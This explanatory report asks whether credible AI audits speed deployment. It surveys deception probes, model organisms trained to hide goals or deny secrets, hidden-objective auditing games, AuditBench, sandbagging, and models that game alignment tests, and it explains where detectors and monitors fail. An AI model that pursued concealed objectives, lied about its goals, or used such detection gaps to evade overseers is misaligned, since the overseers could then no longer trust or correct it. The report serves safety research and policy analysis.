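# Credible AI auditing as a cause of faster deployment and adoption

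## The claim, where it comes from, and the terms it needs

In an AI audit, an auditor checks whether an AI system, or the company that built it, lives up to the claims and standards that outsiders rely on. Developers cannot fully explain how their models arrive at their outputs, and a buyer or regulator often has little besides the developer's word on how safe a model is. Part of the auditor's work is therefore to check whether a model is deceptive, either by stating things that it represents internally as false or by pursuing a goal that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. People do this work to prevent harm, but several of its advocates also expect organisations that trust the results to start using AI sooner, and to accept more capable systems than they otherwise would. If the advocates are right, research done for safety also speeds up deployment.

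### From a research tool to a faster industry

Suppose a bank is considering an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to investigate suspicious payments and then release or freeze the money. The agent does well in the bank's trials, but the managers decline it because nobody at the bank can rule out that it would behave differently in use. For example, it might have learned in training to pursue the goal of closing as many cases as possible, and to write reports that hide how little it looked into the difficult ones. Some months later, an auditing firm with no stake in the developer examines the model's internals and training records for concealed behaviour of this kind, finds none and publishes its conclusion. The bank then buys the same agent, because the audit has changed the managers' beliefs about it.

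Five links lead from a research tool, through a purchase like this one, to faster progress in AI. Each of them can fail.

1. A tool yields evidence about a model. Every such tool makes errors. Its sensitivity is the share of deceptive models (or single responses) that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest ones that it flags wrongly. A tool with low sensitivity or a high false-positive rate gives evidence that is worth little.
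2. An independent body vouches for the result. The body may not get the access it needs, or it may depend for its income on the company whose model it examines.
3. Gatekeepers believe the result. A gatekeeper is a buyer, insurer, regulator or company board whose consent a deployment needs. The bank's managers may distrust the auditor, or may be unable to tell a careful audit from a careless one.
4. Deployment comes sooner, or with a more capable system than the gatekeeper would otherwise have accepted. Nothing changes here if the managers would have bought the agent anyway, perhaps because a rival bank already had one. Nothing changes either if the real obstacle was the price, or a law.
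5. Revenue, use or competition then affects development. The bank's fees help to pay for the training of the next model, the agent's mistakes at the bank show the developer what to fix, and other developers hurry to win the next bank. But a developer with ample investment might have trained the next model by the same date without the bank's money.

If the auditor vouches for results from a poor tool and the bank believes the auditor, the bank buys the agent as readily as it would after a good audit. Explaining this requires separate terms for two properties that everyday speech calls "reliable". An audit is valid if its findings are true often enough for the use people make of them, and credible if outsiders believe it. A method that misses one deceptive model in twenty may be valid for a program that summarises newsletters, but relying on it for one that moves money would be reckless. A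 favourable audit speeds up deployment by being credible, whether or not it is also valid. The bank can therefore end up installing a dangerous agent because it believes an invalid audit, or passing over a harmless one because it doesn't believe a valid audit.

### What the other terms mean

Deception detection covers methods that use a model's outputs or internal activity to judge whether the model is saying or doing something that it represents as false or is concealing. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues but that its developers did not intend and its ordinary behaviour does not reveal, such as the agent's goal of closing as many cases as possible. A hidden-objective audit tries to find out whether a model has such a goal and, if so, what it is. A third-party audit is an examination of a developer's systems, practices or claims by a body independent of the developer, using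 non-public information. An audit can be both kinds at once, as the firm's was in the example, but a developer's own staff can also carry out a hidden-objective audit, and a third-party audit may deal only with whether thieves could copy the model.

This report distinguishes capability advancement, deployment and adoption, which news reports tend to treat alike as "AI progress". Capability advancement means making the most capable systems in existence more capable, or bringing such systems about sooner. Deployment means putting a system to real use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a system as deployed once a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use by internal or external parties. Adoption is the spread of deployed systems across users and tasks. The bank's agent is deployed when the bank switches it on, and adoption grows as two hundred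 other banks follow and the first bank also uses the agent for loan applications. None of this makes any model more capable. The bank's purchase affects capability advancement only if it changes what the developer or a competitor builds next.

Capability spillover is an advance in AI capabilities caused by work done for safety. It is direct if the work improves models, and indirect if it acts through deployment, money or competition. One example of direct spillover comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a model design from December 2022 that was inspired by interpretability work. Its designers proposed it as a way to handle longer inputs than the transformer, the usual design of language models, can handle. *The Risk Reward Tradeoff of Interpretability Research* argues more generally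 that understanding AI better can help people build more capable AI.

Detecting deception seems to carry little of this risk, because a detector examines a model without improving it. The bank's agent was no better at investigating payments after the audit. The indirect path is therefore the main worry for anyone who fears that this kind of safety work speeds up AI.

A gatekeeper's risk tolerance is the highest probability of a hidden fault at which the gatekeeper will still accept a system. Suppose the bank's managers will accept a chance of one in a thousand. They put the chance at one in a hundred before the audit and one in two thousand after it. The audit has brought the agent within their tolerance without changing the tolerance. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each unit of activity safer. If the managers, reassured by the audit, raise the sum that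 the agent may release without a human signature from ten thousand euros to a million, they are compensating, and they may lose some or all of the safety gained from the audit.

### Who makes the claim

Most people who make the claim present it as good news. Miles Brundage and his co-authors state it most fully. Brundage was formerly head of policy at OpenAI, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, and has since co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank. Their paper proposes regular third-party audits, at four levels of assurance, for developers of "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The first of its two main reasons is better safety and security. The second is "confident investment and deployment", and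 in the section on it they write that credible third-party auditing "unlocks broader AI adoption".

They describe four ways in which auditing would speed deployment and adoption. First, each company or government agency that wants to use a frontier system now has to evaluate it alone, and few have the staff. A shared independent assessment makes this checking cheaper, above all for organisations without their own experts. Second, courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying such systems, so an adopter risks being found negligent years later. An audit records evidence of care before anything goes wrong. Third, a careful developer bears costs that a careless one avoids while making the same claims, and audits let buyers tell the two apart. Fourth, some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether because they know too little about the risk, and audits could give them the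 data to cover both developers and the businesses that build on their models.

All of this is plausible, and most of it fits the example of the bank. But it is reasoning about incentives, and the section doesn't estimate how many deployments are waiting for an audit. Direct evidence would have been hard to find, since the paper acknowledges that frontier AI auditing in its full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The paper does point to older industries such as aviation, whose American leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed that aircraft would fall short of their commercial potential without federal safety standards. So the idea is a century old and has appealed to an industry that wanted to grow. However, the Act made a degree of certification mandatory, whereas the bank's audit was private and voluntary.

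In the paper's summary, Brundage and colleagues also say that unclear trustworthiness can discourage deployment where AI would do good and make deployment more likely where it is dangerous. On this account, a valid audit can lead to the deployment of some systems and the rejection or removal of others. Our imaginary bank said no for lack of evidence, then yes once it had an audit. A second bank might have trusted the developer's brochure and installed a faulty agent at once, and an audit would lead it to switch the agent off. Whether auditing speeds up deployment overall then depends on how many gatekeepers resemble each bank and on what the auditors find.

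In *The Launch of AVERI*, his announcement of the institute, Brundage writes that safety and security are "among the biggest barriers to widespread beneficial deployment". He hopes that people will learn to deploy AI confidently across a huge number of uses, many of them high-stakes. He also values audits because they would let competing developers trust one another to keep to common standards, so that nobody gets ahead by cutting corners. If audits ease competitive pressure in this way, they could slow the development of more capable systems even while they speed up the use of existing ones.

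Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case about interpretability tools in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that organisations do not use AI in many high-stakes financial or safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on what an opaque model will do, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. In mortgage assessment the obstacle is legal, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. An audit like the bank's would not remove that obstacle, since finding that a model conceals nothing does not explain why it turned down a particular applicant. In the long run, Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or deceive, and he expects such scans to be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. He bet that interpretability would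 reach that point within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful systems would arrive first, perhaps as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Two points in Amodei's essay bear on the spillover question. He says that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries that place a high value on explanations, and he invites competitors who dislike this to invest in it too. He also compares scanning a model to giving a patient an MRI, prescribing a drug, and repeating the MRI to see whether the drug is working. A developer who uses a deception detector this way is improving the model, because a model that no longer hides its failures is a more useful product even if it can do nothing new. The direct spillover from deception detection is therefore small but not zero.

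American policy papers of the same year tie the argument to national strength. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, starts from a 2021 warning by the National Security Commission on AI that if AI systems are unpredictable in ways that can do serious damage, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. The memo argues that if systems reach human level while still opaque, the government will have to choose between deploying systems it doesn't understand and slowing down while others go ahead. It presents interpretability as a way out that could establish "justified confidence in the prompt adoption of future systems" that match or exceed human abilities. This is one of the plainest statements of the claim, because it covers both earlier use and the use of more capable systems.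 The memo recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy, and count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost.

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, go further and write that "dominance in AI will come from achieving interpretability". The Trump administration took up a milder version in its AI Action Plan. As quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), the plan holds that frontier systems are hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake because they are poorly understood, and that research breakthroughs would let the country use them more fully. These texts are about understanding models in general, with deception as one fault among many, and they say much less than Brundage and colleagues about who would vouch for the results. Their audience may explain some of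 their emphasis. The Federation's memo was written during a fellowship in AI safety policy, and a writer who wants a government to fund safety research has good reason to describe it as a source of national advantage.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, some of whom work for firms with a commercial interest in its argument. Two work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard under which insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Another works for UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products for a fee. Others come from Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models for developers. The AI Underwriting Company also helps fund AVERI, though no single donor provides most of the institute's money, and AVERI does not intend to make auditing its main business. The paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim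 in it, or endorsement by anyone's employer. These commercial interests do not make the argument wrong, but firms of this kind earn more if buyers come to believe they need an audit to deploy AI safely, so the firms' saying so is weak evidence that buyers already believe it. An insurer at least has a reason to want its audits to be valid, because it loses money when they are not.

A few writers describe the same mechanism as a drawback. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it and are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow its deployment, until the problem is solved. Illegible problems are those they overlook or cannot follow. He argues that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for someone concerned with existential risk. Like work on capabilities, he says,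 it brings forward the deployment of artificial general intelligence, which leaves less time for the problems that nobody in charge has noticed. A reply to the post adds that the most important illegible problem may be the habit of basing decisions only on legible ones. In the bank's case, the managers' worry about concealed behaviour was legible, and the audit removed it. If the agent had another fault that had never occurred to them, the audit also led the bank to deploy the agent with that fault.

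Dai and the advocates of auditing disagree about whether this makes faster deployment a capability spillover or the purpose of safety research. They agree on the mechanism, so both assume that gatekeepers delay deployment while a problem they can see remains unsolved. A company board under pressure from competitors might see a one-in-five chance of serious failure and release the system anyway. If the board tolerates that much risk, solving the problem would make the system safer but would not change its release date.

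## What deception detectors and hidden-objective audits can establish

The managers of the imaginary bank cut their estimate of a hidden fault from one in a hundred to one in two thousand because an auditor looked for concealed behaviour and found none. Whether an auditor could justify so large a change depends on how good the tools are, and on which of three findings the auditor has made:

- *This response is deceptive.* The agent wrote that it had checked a customer's past payments, and its internal activity suggests that it represented this statement as false.
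- *This model has a hidden objective.* The agent pursues the goal of closing as many cases as possible, and conceals it.
- *We found no hidden objective.* The auditors searched with certain tools for a certain time and came up with nothing.

A summary for buyers can easily blur the difference between deceiving someone and having a hidden objective. A model can deceive someone in one response because a user told it to, without having a goal of its own to hide, and a model with a hidden objective can answer thousands of unrelated questions honestly. A buyer may also well read "we found no hidden objective" as "there is none". The bank acted on that statement, but an auditor with useless tools could truthfully write it about any model.

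### How a probe flags a deceptive response

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three co-authors, introduced the method that most later work starts from. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe this method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

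1. Collect activations on honest and deceptive text. The researchers take a simple statement, for example about blue whales, and feed it to the model as though the model had written it. They do this once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a deceptive one. The words of the statement are identical, so the difference in activations comes from the instruction. The researchers also drop the last five tokens, which would give away whether the statement is true. The probe then has to pick up an intention to deceive and cannot rely on the content.
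2. Fit a direction that separates the two. If h is the list of activations at one token, the probe computes σ(w·h + b), where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, chooses w and b so that the result is high for the deceptive version and low for the honest one. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and a token scores as more deceptive the further along it the token's activations lie.
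3. Score new responses. The probe scores each token of a response from outside the training data, and the average is the score of the response.
4. Set a threshold. The researchers score a set of ordinary, harmless replies and choose the cut-off that only 1% of them exceed. The probe flags everything above the cut-off, so its false-positive rate is 1% on text of that kind.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*, they could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake. The released code set the cut-off using the scores of individual tokens, but the method as described needs a cut-off for each reply's average score. Correcting the cut-off, without changing the probe, lowered its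 sensitivity on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

Researchers often avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The original probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. An auditor still has to choose a cut-off, so a high AUROC is necessary for a useful detector but doesn't guarantee one.

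### When the lies or the models change

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten sets of responses from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and found an average AUROC of only 0.689. The probe was almost perfect (0.984) where the prompt explicitly told the model to convince the user of something false, but worse than chance (0.374) on one set where the model was pressured to misstate a fact it knew. Probes of this kind also tend to wrongly flag fiction and role-play as deception.

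The researchers then trained probes with dozens of other pairs of instructions, many of them aimed at one kind of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Choosing the best of these probes for each collection raised the average to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing how every probe performed. The best single probe that they could pick beforehand averaged 0.721. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and to use a probe that matches it. That is sensible advice for a bank that mainly fears falsified case reports, but it doesn't help with a hidden objective that nobody at the bank has thought of.

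*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collects lies that open models told for different reasons and about different things, to test how well detectors generalize from one kind of lie to another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tests a range of probes on four of the *Liars' Bench* datasets, using Mistral Small 3.1. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary logistic probe trained on data from elsewhere and of a second probe, which was trained on half of the test set itself using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

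| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, a secret from its training | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column suggests that the model's activations carry the information needed to detect lies, but a direction fitted to one kind of lie doesn't work for another. An AUROC of 0.13 means that a randomly chosen honest answer got a higher deception score than a randomly chosen lie about 87% of the time. Reversing the scores would make the probe a good detector, but an auditor facing an unfamiliar model has no labelled lies to show that the scores need reversing.

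*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists shortcuts that earlier researchers have found behind such failures in deception probes. A probe learns whatever feature happens to separate the honest and deceptive text in its training data, which may be negation, style, or how probable the wording is. When the same feature appears with honesty instead, the probe scores honest text as more deceptive than deceptive text.

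Faulty tests may also explain some of the failures. When Cooney and colleagues checked the harmful multiple-choice set for another model, Llama 3.3 70B, their automated reviewer disagreed with the marked answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. They are unsure how much this affects published results, but even an accurate detector will score poorly if the labels are wrong.

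Labels are hard to get right because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, the model may come to represent the sky as green, or it may produce the sentence automatically. Neither would be a lie. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

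They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen base models. Each one states its secret in its written reasoning and then denies it in the answer to the user. To check that the models had learned more than the denial, they gave them tasks unlike those in training. For example, a model that secretly believed the user was a woman used the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. The models with a secret belief about the user's gender behaved consistently with it in 60% of such tasks with one base model and 78% with the other.

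The standard probe did little better than guessing on these models, which had learned to lie in training. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it lets through, was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on models that had only been instructed to lie. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, and much of the drop in balanced accuracy came from a cut-off that no longer suited the data. A newer probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A separate AI that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but its task was easier because the researchers had kept only transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

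Across 31 open models instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. The researchers could not say whether the same holds for lying that a model learns in training.

More recent work suggests that better probes can recover much of the lost performance. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts and trained larger probes that combine activations from many tokens and several layers. In nearly all of the training examples, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the same transcript or a well-known fact. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues.

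The researchers asked each model whether it had a particular goal, which was only sometimes its real one. Two models could give the same denial word for word, one lying and the other telling the truth, so nobody could tell from the text alone which one was lying. The best probe design reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and 0.63 on the last.

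This is the best evidence so far that a probe can help to expose a hidden goal. But an auditor can't assume that a probe would perform as well in a real audit, because the researchers knew each model's real goal and could name it in the question, and they kept only the lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had confirmed. A much simpler method that needs no probe did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it assigns to an admission and a denial.

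### Looking for an unknown objective

A probe can test whether a model's denial is honest, but somebody has to think of the question first. In a hidden-objective audit, the investigators start without knowing what they are looking for. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game the company ran to test whether people could find a hidden objective this way.

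One team planted a hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that scores replies in imitation of human judgement. The team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. They taught Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku went on to exploit the other five too. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that Haiku had learned that reward models score them highly, so the team concluded that it was pursuing high scores in general. At first its replies readily revealed this objective, so the team also trained it never to reveal it.

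Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had acquired its odd behaviours. Three could examine the model and a sample of its training data, and the fourth had no access to the data. After the teams had investigated freely for a while, the organisers showed each one an odd behaviour and asked for its root cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with training data all gave the correct answer, and the team without it failed. The data mattered because a very small part of it described the reward-model errors. Once a team had found those documents, it could get the full list of errors by reading them or by asking the model about such errors. The teams found the documents in different ways, which included cataloguing the model's quirks in conversation, asking it to rate its own personality, and writing the openings of its answers, which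 sometimes drew out information it had otherwise avoided giving.

The quickest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable idea. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one for reward-model errors that led to the documents. Anthropic's researchers later found the documents just as well with an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence. They had at first been astonished by the team's result, because the tool seemed to have extracted information that was in the model but that it would not output.

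Searching the data with the chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes, but the autoencoder showed that features about reward-model errors were active while the model was writing that recipe. By turning those features on and off, the researchers showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is about as good as evidence for a hidden objective gets, because it connects the training data, the model's internal activity and its behaviour.

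The game was easier than a real audit in at least two ways. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, and they saw a symptom of it before they had to answer. Anthropic warns against strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams, and points out that a real fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it. The result gives outside auditors a reason to insist on seeing training data, which a developer may be reluctant to share.

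### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore had AI agents investigate the same model instead. Because results from one model provide little evidence about audits in general, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*.

Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Every behaviour was implanted in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour, and each way was combined with two methods of training the model not to confess.

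The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could write instructions for the target and converse with it, and in most trials it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it named ten candidate behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another AI write many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

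Tools that look inside the model helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models with the more effective training against confession. One such tool, which pushes the target's activations toward honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often made the models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

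The agent's success rate was much higher in some cases. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with either of two tools that did not use the model's internals.

The way researchers made a model affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain conversation. Nobody knows which type a model with a real hidden objective would resemble. A stronger agent would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they could have got better results from the tools with more work.

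These success rates are a form of sensitivity. They come without a false-positive rate, because every model in the benchmark had something to find and the agent had to name ten suspicions whatever it saw. An audit could also accuse a model falsely. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, from which most AuditBench targets are derived, 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training. It wrongly answered yes to four, including whether it had a hidden objective. An auditor therefore has to investigate a confession before treating it as a finding.

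### When the audit finds nothing

When an auditor reports a hidden objective, others can check the finding by provoking the behaviour again, reading the training data, or switching off a feature and watching what changes. When an auditor finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how often the same search would have caught a hidden objective if there had been one. AuditBench's agent with its best tool identified the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs. There is no such figure for objectives that arise by accident in the training of a commercial model.

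Cooney and colleagues describe what an auditor would need to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal to escape". The auditor would need the detector's miss rate from tests in which a hostile team had tried its best to make detection hard. The test models would have to hold the beliefs they denied. The miss rate would have to apply to the audited model, and that model would have to behave during tests as it does in use. The researchers conclude that claims at this level of confidence are "well out of reach for current methods". The bank's managers had accepted a figure of one in two thousand, a hundred times smaller than 5%.

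One weakness of this evidence is that results for planted objectives may not carry over to natural ones. Researchers plant a behaviour with short, narrow extra training, which tends to leave traces that are easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a goal that developed gradually over the whole of training might be spread more thinly and be harder to find. Cooney and colleagues trained their models to imitate a model that had been instructed to keep a secret, and they also warn that lying which emerges in other ways may look different inside the model. They think current tests could overestimate or underestimate how hard detection is.

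A lie detector also misses anything that the model doesn't represent as a lie. A model can have a bad goal without representing that it has one, and so sincerely deny it. This may explain why Hollinsworth and colleagues got their worst result on a model that had learned to underperform on mathematics questions in English. Their probe barely distinguished its false denials from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. When they first put an example of the underperformance into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They suspect that without the reminder the model did not believe it had the goal.

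Hollinsworth and colleagues also built a model that steers customers who want to rent computer chips towards a fictional supplier called Bird Labs, but only if its instructions describe the customer as a business. The model denied this goal to business customers, and the probe caught 94% of these lies while wrongly flagging 2% of honest answers. When the model denied the goal to customers on the free plan, the probe caught only 2% of the denials, so an auditor who tested the free version would have found almost nothing. They conclude that probes will be of limited use for ambitious audits before deployment until researchers better understand how a model takes on different characters in different settings.

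Test recognition makes this worse, because the audit itself may change the model's behaviour. Cooney and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report and a March 2026 post by Thomas Read and Joseph Bloom about an open model that games tests of its alignment. If a capable model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test's error rates don't apply to its later use. As far as Cooney and colleagues knew, nobody had studied this directly for lie detection. They think it may be easier to deal with in lie detection than elsewhere, because researchers can measure whether a detector has failed and train against the failure.

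A model's written reasoning gave the best results on Cooney and colleagues' own models, but it may become less useful too. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several incidents in which developers accidentally put pressure on that reasoning during training, which can make it a worse guide to what the model is doing. They also cite work suggesting that models can do more and more without written reasoning.

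### Whether interpretability can close the gap

The case for looking inside models is that the alternatives are weak. Amodei compares asking a model about its intentions to asking somebody whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you can't rely on it, because deceit is what you're looking for. When he wrote this in 2025, Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic had by then found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

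Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to find this argument convincing. He explains why he no longer does in a May 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He agrees with advocates that a sufficiently sophisticated model could produce whatever behaviour people want to see, but says they hold tools that look inside the model to a lower standard than behavioural tests. The interpretability tools also make errors, and there is no ground truth to check their results against.

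Nanda thinks the hardest problem is proving a negative. An auditor who finds no sign of deception inside a model may have missed it, and it isn't clear whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough to rule deception out. One reader replied that if you understood 99.9% of the model, you could run only that part. Another answered that, as far as he knew, existing explanations covered roughly 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they addressed.

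Nanda doesn't think testing behaviour from outside will produce high reliability either. His claim is about superintelligent systems, and he suggests 99.9% reliability as a rough standard for stopping a catastrophe. He is not very confident, since large numbers of AI researchers might one day make discoveries he can't foresee. Meanwhile, he recommends combining imperfect methods, including interpretability, whose errors are unlikely to coincide.

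In AuditBench, the more elaborate tools mostly did worse than well-designed conversation, which supports his scepticism about them. One commenter on his post argued that such results may not carry over to commercial models, because companies put far more effort into making those models sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. What a commercial model says may therefore be a poorer guide to its goals, and its internal activity a relatively better one. This is plausible, but the benchmarks can't settle it because their targets are all test models.

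Nanda has since become more enthusiastic about the simplest tools. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he calls himself "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he describes how his team gave up trying to understand models completely and turned to work it can check on current systems.

Probes do have one well-supported use, monitoring agents as they work. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a secret side task as well. On one test, their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 at spotting the steps that served the side task, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. In another comparison, they set each detector to flag 1% of harmless steps. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage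 points more of the harmful steps than a monitor running on Kimi K3, a large open model, at a fraction of the cost.

The researchers still expect false positives to be a problem in real deployments. But a monitor checks what the agent is doing now, in the setting where the bank uses it, and can be used without first establishing that the model has no hidden goal. On present evidence, the bank would have had better reason to switch the agent on with a probe attached than to rely on the auditor's clean report.

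## What makes outsiders believe an audit, and when they are wrong to

The managers of the imaginary bank could not have repeated the auditor's work. They never learned how often the auditor's tools miss a hidden objective, and few of them would have known how to interpret that figure. They knew the auditor had no stake in the developer, had seen material the public cannot see, and had put its name to the conclusion. Those are sensible reasons to believe someone, but all three can also be true of a worthless audit.

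### Why a developer's own word counts for little

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why buyers discount what sellers tell them, using the example of used cars. A seller knows whether the car is sound and the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find the offer too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale is now worse, so buyers lower their offers and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case trade stops, even though many buyers would pay a fair price for a good car.

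Suppose one developer spends ten million dollars looking for hidden objectives in its agent, while a rival spends nothing and makes the same claim of rigorous testing in its brochure. The bank can't tell the two agents apart and won't pay extra for the first, so the careful developer gains no customers from its spending. Brundage and colleagues expect this adverse selection in a market without audits.

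A developer's own safety report is still informative because its staff have the training data, logs and unreleased versions of the model, which outsiders usually lack. But the staff work for a company that wants to launch. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a release date. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where the manufacturer certified too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

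An independent auditor can do better than the developer's staff only under certain conditions. It needs access to the non-public material and the expertise to interpret it. It must gain nothing from a favourable answer. It must be free to publish, because if the developer can suppress bad reports, the good ones that appear are weak evidence about the model. It must also face consequences for getting the answer wrong, or it has little reason to keep looking for problems.

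A bank reading an AI audit can check who paid for it and who approved the text, but it cannot easily check how good the auditors were or how hard they looked. A developer that wants a cheap favourable verdict will therefore save money by hiring less skilled auditors and having them do less work, because the bank won't notice.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell outsiders how much checking supports an audit's conclusions. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates, which they call very uncertain. The dates are their January 2026 forecasts and assume someone invests in the necessary methods.

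| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through its ordinary interface, with written reasoning; a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment by the company | Now |
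| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals; subsets of the training data; records of computing use; staff in several departments | Faults in whatever the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, all training data, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring or hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
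| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

A level 1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust and might conclude only that "within our three-week evaluation using API access" (access through the ordinary software interface), the team found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers get.

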